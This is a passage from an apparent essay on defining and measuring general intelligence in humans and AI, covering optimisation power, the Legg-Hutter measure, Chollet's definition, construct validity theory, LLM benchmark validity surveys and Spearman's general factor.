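Utilities would supply the missing distances, but the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. One repair in the 2023 review measures every outcome's utility from the worst outcome, then calculates the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This cancels out the zero and the unit, but makes the score depend far too much on the worst outcome. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 10, 9 and 0. The best one accounts for 10/19 of the total, which gives a score of 0.93 bits. If someone adds an imaginary outcome with a utility of minus a million and no chance of occurring, the share falls to about a third and the score rises to 1.58 bits, although the possible outcomes are the same. The repair also fails to capture the distances it was designed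 to measure, because without the imaginary outcome, the second-best result scores 0 bits however close it comes to the best.

John Wentworth, who made the prediction about bacteria, found an exact link between utility and bits. Give each outcome a probability proportional to $2^{u(x)}$, and let $Z$ be the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If we then write down the outcomes of action $a$ in a code designed for those probabilities, the average length in bits is

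$$-\sum_x p(x\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{2^{u(x)}}{Z} \;=\; \log_2 Z - \sum_x p(x\mid a)\,u(x)$$

The last sum is the expected utility, so each extra unit of it saves exactly one bit. However, doubling all the utilities also doubles the number of bits saved, even though it doesn't change what the agent wants. The review offers no measure that uses utilities and avoids these faults.

Finally, optimisation power doesn't account for the number of attempts, the time or the resources used. Someone who tries all 1,024 settings and keeps the best scores 10 bits, the same as the engineer who reads the wiring diagram and sets the switches once. A reader of *Optimization* remarked that if you ignore these factors, the best method is usually to try everything.

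### From optimisation power to intelligence

The economist Robin Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people achieve things that were unlikely beforehand. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. The next day he defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

Yudkowsky included *efficient* to account for differences in wealth. If two equally intelligent rivals have different resources, the richer one usually wins, so he proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used. *Cross-domain* excludes systems like Deep Blue, which could only play chess. If the rules had let Kasparov win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. Likewise, a tiger will follow you if you run and wait below if you climb a tree, but it has no defence against poisoned meat. Yudkowsky considered natural selection powerful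 but extremely stupid. It works across domains because it can act on anything that affects reproduction, but it requires millions of real experiments where a graduate student can think for an hour.

Hanson didn't accept the division, and a simple calculation supports his objection. Suppose a program draws outcomes at random from a huge space and keeps the best one. It has about 10.8 bits on average after a thousand draws and about 20.8 after a million. Its bits per draw have fallen by a factor of about 500, even though the same program has only run for longer. Hanson instead proposed a *production function*, an equation that gives a system's output on a task for any combination of inputs. Researchers could then ask how much output rises when one input changes and the others stay fixed, as they already do when they study how people's output varies with IQ.

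Yudkowsky asked how anyone would measure output when it is a scientific hypothesis or the design of a drug. Market prices help, but he argued that a creative intelligence often finds a way to skip the intermediate products that economists count, and might even do away with money. Hanson admitted that grouping diverse tasks and inputs is hard, but thought it would be harder still without markets. The list of inputs also depends on the goal. A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up, *economic definition of intelligence*, pointed out that something is a resource only if spending it leaves less for another purpose, so one can't divide by "resources" without knowing what else the agent wants. Hanson seems to me right about the division, and Yudkowsky about the difficulty of the alternative.

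In 2011 Hanson raised a more basic doubt. He suspected that "intelligence" is a name for whatever makes a system better at mental tasks, rather than for a single mechanism. He compared it to "betterness". Somebody who discovered a general theory of betterness could use it to become better at everything, including improving the theory, and soon make the whole world better. Nobody expects this, because "better" describes what we want, and we have no reason to think that all better things share a mechanism. *The Futility of Intelligence* makes a similar criticism, that people can explain anything by intelligence, just as they once could by magic.

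One reader replied to Hanson that a better cup of tea and a better planet obviously have no common mechanism, but all intelligent behaviour might well have one, and improving it would improve performance in general. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) compares intelligence to strength. Arms and legs have different muscles, but testosterone and training strengthen both, so it makes sense to call one person stronger than another. Hanson's doubt has more force if mental abilities don't rise and fall together in this way. How closely they do is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between humans and machines.

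### A sum over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter avoided choosing domains by including every environment that a computer could simulate. In 2007 they turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ is the set of all computable environments. In each environment $\mu$ the agent acts, observes what happens and receives rewards, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is its expected total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. The weights sum to at most 1, so an agent's score can't exceed 1.

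The rewards define the agent's goal in each environment, so nobody has to guess it. A chess program scores almost zero because it does well in very few environments. An agent that can learn simple regularities of any kind scores much higher. But the measure ignores how much computation an agent uses, so the agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter called AIXI, could not run on any real computer.

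Nobody can compute the score itself either. To find the shortest program for an environment, you would need to check all the shorter candidates, but some of these run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. The score also adds up results from infinitely many environments. Legg and Joel Veness estimated the sum in 2011 by testing agents on a random sample of short programs, but they first had to choose a programming language.

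The length of a program depends on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs it. If the machine's language has a built-in command for chess, the program for a chess environment is short and chess carries a lot of weight. Switching machines changes the length of each shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of $2^{100}$. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable way of behaving, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum and another on which it scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. For example, one can design a language in which by far the shortest program describes a world that rewards an agent for always answering "no". An agent that can do nothing else would then get an almost perfect intelligence score. AIXI designed for one machine can score close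 to the minimum on another.

Nobody would choose such a perverse language in practice, and a versatile learner may well score higher than a chess program under any sensible one. But the formula doesn't define which languages are sensible. Choosing a language therefore means deciding how to weight the possibilities, which was also the problem with the eleventh switch.

### How much a system needs in order to learn

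François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the original ARC puzzles, criticised a different feature of such measures in 2019. Developers can buy almost any level of skill at a given task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone says little about intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, over a stated range of tasks. In simplified form, a system's credit for one task is

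$$\text{credit} = \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

and its intelligence is the average over all the tasks. The difficulty of generalising is high when the test situations differ a lot from those in training. If two players start with equal knowledge of an unfamiliar board game and reach the same standard, one after 20 games and the other after 2 million, their results are the same, but the first has far more intelligence in Chollet's sense.

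This excludes a system that has memorised the answers, which would score well on both optimisation power and the Legg and Hutter measure. But it is hard to apply, because Chollet defined prior knowledge and experience by the lengths of shortest programs, which can't be computed exactly either, and because outsiders rarely know what a commercial model saw in training. His formula counts information but leaves out electricity, computing time and money. In practice he used puzzles meant to be new to everyone who attempts them, with prior knowledge limited to basics such as objects and counting. He also restricted the range to tasks that matter to humans, because he thought a measure covering every conceivable task would not be meaningful.

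### Separating how much from how evenly

A single score can still conceal what a system can't do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that the usual scale from narrow to human-level AI places narrow systems below humans, even though they do some tasks better. In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed two numbers instead of one. Both come from a curve that shows what share of the tasks at each level of difficulty a system can solve. *Capability*, $\Psi$, is the area under the curve. *Generality* is highest when the system solves everything up to some level and nothing above it. To calculate it, they take the average difficulty $H$ of the tasks that the system solved, compute the *spread*

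$$S = \sqrt{\Psi\,(2H - \Psi)}$$

and define generality as $1/S$. The table applies this to three imaginary systems, on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| System | Capability | Average difficulty solved | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves everything above 5, nothing below | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

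All three solve half the tasks, but only the top one is sure to solve every task easier than one it has solved. The metric relies on the assumption that a system with a gap in some subject will fail easy tasks there while solving harder ones elsewhere. It doesn't measure how many subjects the tasks cover.

The researchers found such gaps when people and computer programs had to continue series of letters. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions solved difficult series of the kind they were built for but failed easy ones that followed another pattern, so they had high capability but less generality than most of the 48 humans. In a separate test, 496 people attempted 23 mazes. No statistical factor explained more than about 12% of the variation between participants, yet some individuals were very general by the new metric. This supports the claim that the metric describes individuals,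 unlike the general factor, which describes a population.

A system's measured generality depends on how one measures difficulty. When the researchers applied the generality measure to 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, more capable programs tended to be less general under one measure of difficulty, but there was no relevant trend under another. If "difficult" means that most systems fail, a system's generality depends on which other systems took the test. Measuring difficulty by a property of the task itself, such as the size of a maze, at least avoids this circularity.

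### LeCun and Hassabis on whether any intelligence is general

These choices explain much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis in December 2025 over whether general intelligence exists. Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, citing the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. By "general" he meant that a system's architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought human brains and today's large AI models both came close to this, and cited the invention of chess and the Boeing 747 as evidence of what brains that evolved for hunting and gathering can do.

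LeCun replied that they mostly disagreed about vocabulary. He agreed that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything, but said that person would be hopelessly slow at most problems. He wanted to count performance with limited resources, and supported this with a calculation about vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is on or off, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible signals, and $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort them into two groups. A brain with $10^{14}$ connections, at 32 bits each, could represent at most $2^{3.2\times10^{15}}$ of these ways, a vanishingly small share.

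The arithmetic is correct, but it gives every way of sorting the signals the same weight, just as the original version of optimisation power does with outcomes. Almost all of these sortings are patternless lists that nobody could write down or would want a brain to learn. The Legg and Hutter measure gives such tasks practically no weight. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* similarly calls the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting as they stand, since nobody needs a system that performs well in every environment. It then raises a better point in LeCun's favour, that a generalist might be far worse than a specialist at each task. Humans do have specialities. According to *general intelligence*, people learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively much easier.

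By LeCun's count, no brain or computer that fits in the universe could be general. Hassabis's criterion, taken literally, would make even an old home computer general, because with unlimited time and memory it could learn any computable pattern by trying every possible program. We can't use either sense of "general" to judge whether a human is more general than a chimpanzee. To do that, we have to specify which tasks they will face and how much time they will have.

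## Construct validity: testing a concept through a network of predictions

Choosing a test's tasks and time limit determines what the test contains, but not what its scores mean. A model might complete most of 300 timed tasks because it is generally capable, because its training included similar tasks, or because it writes in a style the graders like. We can't find out which by comparing its score with its actual general capability, because nobody has a separate measure of that.

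Psychologists had the same trouble with anxiety and intelligence. An employer can check a hiring test against later job performance, but a psychologist measuring a personality trait has no such criterion. She could ask psychiatrists to rate the same people, but their ratings are only another imperfect measure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter, which is hardly better evidence than a test score.

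Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing the interpretation of a score as one would test any other scientific theory. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of a construct. To establish it, a researcher first writes down how the construct should relate to other constructs and to things people can observe. Cronbach and Meehl called this set of statements a *nomological network* (*nomos* is Greek for law) and held that it gives the construct its meaning. The researcher then derives predictions from the network, collects data, and keeps or revises the interpretation depending on the result. A construct can be many steps away from observation, but at least some statements in the network must concern observable things, because otherwise no evidence could refute it.

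In their main example, scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. If the test is only meant to predict sweating, no further evidence is needed. But if someone claims it measures proneness to anxiety, a rival can answer that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Anxious students should also seem tense to their fraternity brothers and think less efficiently after a painful electric shock, and X correlates with both (0.45 and 0.55). If X measured ambition, it should correlate with social class and career aims, but it hardly correlates with either.

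The network has to be explicit enough for others to accept or reject. If one researcher counts only open assaults as aggression and another also counts suppressed hostility, evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggression will convince the other that it doesn't. The two engineers who argued about Astra and Fable 5.1 had this problem because neither had said how much mathematics and software should each count toward general intelligence.

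New results can also change what the construct means. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who builds an intelligence test from seven parts. Scores for vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities rise and fall together, while reaction time and two tests of perception correlate only weakly with them. He concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a block puzzle explained in mime turns out to depend strongly on the factor those four tests share, and he has to revise his conclusion. Researchers may even come to trust a test more than the criterion they first used to validate it. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because it tended to agree with schoolteachers. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists looked for an explanation in his study skills or in the teachers' judgement.

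### Agreement between unlike methods

Two tests can correlate because they use the same method, even if they measure different traits. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every test combines a trait with a method, such as a questionnaire or ratings by classmates, and that scores reflect both. They therefore asked for two kinds of evidence. *Convergent* evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. *Discriminant* evidence is a weak correlation with measures of traits that are supposed to be different. To collect both, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and arrange all the correlations in a grid.

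Campbell and Fiske wanted two methods of measuring one trait to correlate well above zero. This correlation should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods, and preferably higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. Finally, the traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher compares.

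Few studies met these demands. In 1934 Kelley and Krey published data on schoolchildren who had rated each other's personalities and taken a word-association test. The children's ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74 with each other. But the test's courtesy scores correlated only 0.13 with the courtesy ratings and 0.14 with the honesty ratings, so the ratings measured little that was specific to courtesy.

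A test can also fail because it correlates too highly with tests of something else. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test was supposed to measure an ability distinct from ordinary mental alertness. In Robert Thorndike's data from 1936, its subtest for sense of humour correlated 0.31 with its subtest for recognising other people's mental states, but 0.40 with a vocabulary test. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data totally failed to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension.

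Similarly, AI models' scores on a law benchmark and a physics benchmark may correlate only because both use multiple-choice questions. A tester could check this by adding essay questions in both subjects. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from *convergent* and *discriminant* requirements of this kind and applies them to benchmark scores through a statistical model of underlying factors.

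### A small network for general capability

Suppose a laboratory gives 300 tasks to 40 models and proposes that the total score measures general capability, meaning the ability to reach assigned goals in many domains within a fixed time and budget. Before collecting more data, it writes down five predictions and the results that would count against them. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it | What the failure would suggest |
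|---|---|---|
| **New questions.** Higher scorers also do better on a test that outsiders write after the models are finished | Correlation below 0.6 | The models had seen similar tasks, or the score reflects skills peculiar to the 300 tasks |
| **Rewording.** Scores barely change when testers rephrase the instructions | Typical change of more than 3 points | The score partly measures luck with the wording |
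| **Answer length.** Scores have little to do with how long the answers are | Correlation above 0.3 | The graders reward length |
| **Coaching.** Practice on similar tasks raises the score only if it also improves other work | A gain of 10 points on the test and none elsewhere | Developers can raise the score without raising capability |
| **Work.** Higher scorers in January complete more of a firm's real jobs in June | Correlation below 0.3 | The tested ability matters little in these jobs |

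The predictions are deliberately different from one another. Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to success with very different predictions than with similar ones, because a single rival explanation is unlikely to account for all the successes. For instance, leaked questions might explain a high score on the 300 tasks, but not on questions written after the models were trained.

Rewording a prompt is a serious test because even trivial changes can alter a model's answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, reports that extra spaces, changed punctuation or reordered examples could shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In one experiment on moral dilemmas, researchers reversed many of the GPT models' preferences just by changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Most of these results come from 2024 and 2025,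 so newer models may well be less sensitive to wording, but they need to be tested.

The coaching prediction comes from an old distinction between coaching that also improves a pupil's schoolwork and coaching that only makes the pupil better at taking tests. A higher intelligence test score correctly reflects the improvement after the first kind of coaching, but counts against the test after the second.

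A hard problem may require a long answer, so the laboratory could compare answers to the same question, or at least require the score to correlate much more strongly with results on new questions than with length. It could also estimate roughly how much an unrelated trait affects the score. Suppose capability is defined as independent of length, but the score correlates 0.4 with length. Then at least $0.4^2$, or 16%, of the variation in scores has nothing to do with capability. If the score also correlates 0.6 with another sign of capability, this suggests that at least $0.6^2$, or 36%, of the variation reflects capability. Capability therefore seems to account for between 36% and 84% of the variation. Cronbach and Meehl made this calculation with the same figures for a test of creativity. They called the lower limit tentative because the two measures might overlap for some irrelevant reason.

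### What a failed prediction leaves open

Suppose the other four predictions succeed, but high scorers do no better at the firm's jobs than low scorers. The laboratory derived its prediction about work from three assumptions: that the score measures general capability, that more capable models complete more of these jobs, and that the study was a fair test. The failure shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which. The score may measure something else, or the jobs may depend mostly on whether employees give the model the right documents. The firm may also have tried only the five best models, whose scores were too close together for a real relationship to show up.

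We can calculate how far each assumption should suffer. Suppose that before the study the laboratory was 80% sure of the test, 70% sure that capability helps with these jobs and 90% sure of the study's design, and that it treated these as independent. The chance that all three assumptions are true is $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.504$. If the prediction succeeds when they are all true and fails otherwise, then after a failure

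$$P(\text{test is sound} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.8 - 0.504}{1 - 0.504} \approx 0.60$$

By the same method, confidence in the link between capability and work falls from 70% to 40%, and confidence in the study falls from 90% to 80%. Confidence falls most for the assumption that was least certain at the start. If earlier successes had already made the laboratory 95% sure of the test, the same failure would lower confidence in the test only to 88%, but would lower confidence in the link to work to 25%. So the results on new questions matter even when the failed prediction is about work.

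The laboratory could narrow down the explanation further by asking experienced engineers to rank the same 40 models after a month of use. If their ranking predicts success at the firm and the test score doesn't, the test probably measures capability poorly. If neither predicts success, the link between capability and this kind of work looks doubtful.

The laboratory may then revise its theory to say that capability helps only when a model has all the relevant documents. This is plausible, but the laboratory thought of it after seeing the data, so the data can't be evidence for it. Cronbach and Meehl required fresh data after any change to the test or the network, normally before publication. They knew that researchers are tempted to think "so much the worse for the theory" when a favourite test fails, and wrote that "this way lies delusion" unless the researcher goes on to work with a better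 theory. Ngo asked Yudkowsky for advance predictions for a similar reason.

### Messick, Kane and Borsboom

Other testing theorists disagreed with Cronbach and Meehl about what should be validated. Samuel Messick in 1989, and later Michael Kane, wanted to validate the interpretations and uses of a score. The current American testing standards list five kinds of evidence, which Lin traces to Messick: whether the tasks cover the subject, how test-takers arrive at their answers, whether the parts of the test fit together, how scores relate to other variables, and what happens when people use the scores. By this view, the same score can be good enough for choosing a program to draft letters but far too weak for deciding which models a government should restrict.

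Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, summarises two objections. The first is that validity becomes extremely broad. If harmful uses count against a test, an accurate blood test seems to become less valid when insurers misuse the results. A follower of Messick could reply that the insurers' use is invalid even though the chemistry is sound. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that an argument about what we may infer from a reasoning score leaves reasoning itself undefined. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

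Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argued against basing validity on a network of predictions. They considered a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They wanted researchers to study how an attribute produces the scores instead of how it relates to other attributes.

An example from AI shows why correlations might not satisfy Borsboom and his co-authors. Newer models generally do better on most tests, so a model's release date would probably predict its results on new questions and its success at work. It would also pass the rewording check, since rephrasing the instructions doesn't change the date. But if a developer damaged a model so that it could no longer do arithmetic, its release date would stay the same. Borsboom and his co-authors can therefore explain at once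 why a date doesn't measure capability. A defender of networks has to add another prediction, for instance that the measure separates good from bad models released in the same month. Cronbach and Meehl would have accepted such an addition, since they recommended experiments in which researchers change something and see whether the scores respond. But the first five predictions in a network may not be enough, and asking a causal question is a good way to find the missing one.

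Freiesleben thinks that the causal account requires too much when applied to language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave as people do when they reason. Researchers studying the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for reasoning as a whole. Lin is more sympathetic to the causal account. A model may endorse the sentence "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and we can't determine from good statistics whether the model has anything of the kind. Some models have agreed both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts.

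General capability, defined by outcomes, is an easier case than anxiety because it doesn't require feelings. But it works poorly as a cause, because the ability to solve problems hardly explains why a model solved one, and Borsboom and his colleagues wanted an explanation.

### A network borrowed from human psychology

Freiesleben proposes using Cronbach and Meehl's networks for language models. This avoids the question of what exists inside a model. It is also practical, because anyone can run another benchmark on the same model, whereas psychologists can rarely get the same volunteers to sit dozens of tests.

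He sets out four steps. Researchers first state which narrow tasks make up a capability and how the capability relates to others. They then build benchmarks for the tasks and check that the questions are representative and that independent benchmarks for the same task agree. Next they combine the task scores into a score for each capability and compare the correlations between these scores with those in the network. Finally, they resolve any conflicts by changing the benchmarks or the network.

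For the first step, Freiesleben suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from human test results. It arranges abilities in three layers, with narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Whether this factor really exists in people's heads is a separate dispute. In his simplified example, reasoning should correlate with working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, but not with emotional intelligence.

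Some evidence suggests that machines don't fit the human pattern of correlations. Freiesleben mentions studies in which language models were strong at reasoning but weak in working memory. A positive correlation allows for exceptions, so one such model doesn't refute it, and researchers need results from many models to test the network. Lin describes a more general problem, that correlations between a model's psychological measures can shift with the wording of the prompt, the measurement format or the choice of model. If they shift that much, there is no stable pattern to compare with the human one.

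We also doubt that working memory is the same kind of thing in a machine as in a person. A person can't acquire a larger working memory, but developers can enlarge a model's by letting it read longer documents or connecting it to a file where it keeps notes. The adapter that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 did something similar. So the relation between memory and reasoning in a set of AI systems may depend on which software their developers attached, and could change within months. We have no reason to expect it to match the relation in people.

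Freiesleben acknowledges that he is borrowing a theory of human cognition and that a network for language models may differ. He would start from the human one because people will read the word "reasoning" in its human sense. Someone who hears that a model reasons well will also expect it to remember what they said ten minutes ago. This seems a good reason to test the human network, since users would learn from its failure which of their expectations to drop, but it isn't evidence that the network is true of machines.

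His advice on conflicts is riskier. He thinks researchers should often doubt the benchmarks first, because their developers are only beginning to validate them properly. By the calculation above, that is correct only if the network starts out more credible than the benchmarks. The human theory is supported by decades of data, but only about humans. If researchers answer every mismatch by writing a new benchmark until the correlations come out as expected, the borrowed network will have no empirical content for machines. They can prevent this by stating in advance which correlations, across how many models, would make them abandon the network.

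Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists followed Cronbach and Meehl's recommendation to test constructs through networks of predictions, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes abandoning these networks and judging theories by how well they explain things.

### How language-model benchmarks fare

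*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) is the most thorough survey of how benchmark builders justify their scores. It started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published from 2018 or 2020 (depending on the conference) through 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining articles and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, the experts recorded what it was supposed to measure, its tasks and scoring rules, and what its builders concluded.

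About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks rested on a widely accepted definition. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% reported uncertainty or ran a statistical test when comparing models, and without that a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance. Just over half (53%) offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 35% compared it with other benchmarks for something similar, which Campbell and Fiske would have considered the minimum.

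Most articles had only one main reviewer. When second reviewers independently coded 46 of them, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The survey also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and everything since 2024.

Bean and colleagues recommend, among other things, separating the target ability from incidental ones, checking whether models have seen the questions, and analysing mistakes. They illustrate this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that its creators considered useful for probing informal reasoning. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three. When other researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, scores dropped significantly, probably because models had already seen the originals.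 GSM8K thus failed a test close to the new-questions prediction. Bean and colleagues still consider it a generally valid benchmark for school mathematics, but want people to be clearer when they use it to discuss logical reasoning.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) base their framework in *Measurement to Meaning* on this difference between narrow and broad claims. They start with the claim and ask whether it concerns a criterion, which one can measure directly, or a construct, and then how far it goes beyond what the test measured. They distinguish five kinds of validity. Three concern whether the test covers the relevant content, whether it predicts or agrees with an accepted standard, and whether it measures the intended construct. The other two concern whether results hold in other settings and what happens when people act on those results. The last kind now matters in practice because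 the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by their systemic risk.

Salaudeen and colleagues apply the framework to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, using only the evidence in the article that introduced it. The claim that a model can answer questions of this type is fairly safe, because experts wrote the questions and did much better on them than non-experts. The claim that the model can answer scientific questions in general needs evidence that GPQA scores predict results on other examinations, and the article had none. The claim that the model has a general ability to reason needs the most support. Nobody had compared GPQA with other tests of reasoning, or shown that high scores came from reasoning rather than knowledge of the subject. Salaudeen and colleagues identify what is missing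 but leave the construction of an explicit network for AI to others.

Reviewers were still making similar complaints in 2026. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) drew 730 recommendations from 52 studies of how to evaluate AI and found agreement that reporting was a weak point. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) observed in August that construct validity had received little attention in practice.

Some predictions don't require a construct. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that if scores on olympiad problems reliably predict scores on textbook algebra, people can use the olympiad scores to make that prediction without knowing whether they measure reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about predicting sweating palms. But they added that a counsellor often has to forecast how someone will behave in a situation for which there is no data, and must then rely on what psychologists know about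 anxiety in general. A firm that buys a general-purpose model is in much the same position, because it will want to use the model for jobs nobody has tested it on.

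## The general factor in human test scores: computation, explanations and predictive value

For people, the usual basis for such a forecast is that someone who does well at one mental task tends to do well at others. The British psychologist Charles Spearman put numbers on this tendency in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). At a preparatory school, he compared the pupils' standing in four subjects with their musical talent and with how well they could tell two nearly identical tones apart. He found these correlations:

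| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Psychologists call it a *positive manifold* when every test in a set correlates positively with every other. This pattern was not inevitable, since classics and mathematics might have correlated negatively if pupils who spent their evenings on Greek had neglected their algebra.

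Spearman also noticed that the correlations nearly always fall as one reads to the right or down the table. He explained this by supposing that every subject depends to some degree on one general function, and otherwise on abilities specific to that subject. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the degrees for two subjects, their correlation is $a_1a_2$, as in the earlier example of a pupil's marks. A subject that depends heavily on the general function, as classics seems to, will therefore correlate strongly with all the others.

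This explanation can be tested. If one general function is responsible for the correlations, then splitting any four subjects into two pairs and multiplying the two correlations gives $a_1a_2a_3a_4$, however the subjects are paired. For classics, English, mathematics and music, the three possible pairings give 0.40, 0.36 and 0.40, which are fairly close. But Latin translation correlated 0.66 with Latin grammar, and French prose 0.71 with French dictation, while the Latin tasks correlated only 0.59 on average with the French ones. The product is 0.47 when the tasks are paired within each language and 0.35 when they are paired across languages, so the two Latin tasks must share something that the French ones lack. Spearman accepted this and claimed only that a general function explains the correlations between subjects that are "at all dissimilar".

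He also corrected his figures for errors of measurement, which make correlations look weaker than they are. To demonstrate the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's rounds correlated 0.74 with one another, the woman's 0.36, and the man's with the woman's 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by $\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.36}$ gives about 1, which is correct because both had aimed at the same bands. He was less careful when he applied the method to musical ability. There the formula gave 1.04, although a correlation cannot exceed 1, and he averaged it with 0.96 from a second formula to get exactly 1.00. From this weak evidence, he concluded that whatever music and pitch discrimination have in common is identical to what the school subjects have in common.

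### Computing a general factor

The simplest way to combine many test scores into one number is to take the weighted sum that varies most from person to person, which statisticians call the *first principal component*.

Suppose five tests all correlate 0.5 with one another. Put the scores in standard units, so that each test has a variance of 1 and the five together have a variance of 5. The tests are interchangeable, so they get equal weights. The variance of the plain sum is the total of all 25 entries in the correlation table, five 1s (each test with itself) and twenty 0.5s, which makes 15. To compare this fairly with the variance of a single test, we scale the weights so that their squares add up to one, which divides the variance by 5 and leaves 3. The component therefore accounts for 3 of the 5 units of variance, or 60%. For $k$ tests that all correlate at $r$, the same steps give

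$$\text{share of variance} = \frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

Spearman's six measures correlate 0.61 on average, and the formula gives 68%. The exact calculation also gives 68%, with the largest weight on classics and the smallest on music.

A component is only a summary, which can be calculated from any set of scores. In a *factor model*, such as the earlier one for a pupil's marks, an unobserved factor produces the correlations, so the tests are uncorrelated among people with the same value of the factor. Data can refute such a model, as the Latin and French tasks did for a model with only one factor. The two methods also give different percentages. In the five-test example, each test depends on the factor with a strength of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, so the factor accounts for 50% of the variance. The first component accounts for 60% because it also includes the parts specific to each test. Even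 five uncorrelated tests, which have no common factor, have a first component with 20% of the variance. With fifty tests that correlate at 0.5, the component's share falls to 51%, and the difference between the methods hardly matters.

### The same 60% without a general ability

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed that a positive manifold doesn't require a general ability. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small elements, such as habits and pieces of knowledge, and that they are independent, so having one says nothing about having any other. Each test draws on 500 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of what they have. Half of the elements in one test will also be in the next, so any two tests share about 250. These account for half the variance of each test, and the tests correlate at 0.5. In general, if each test draws a fraction $p$ of $N$ elements,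 then

$$r = \frac{p^2N}{pN} = p$$

Five such tests have a first component with 60% of the variance, exactly as if a single ability stood behind them all.

The component does not seem to come from a general ability among the elements that all the tests share. There are about 31 such elements with five tests but only about one with ten, and with ten tests the component still accounts for 55% of the variance.

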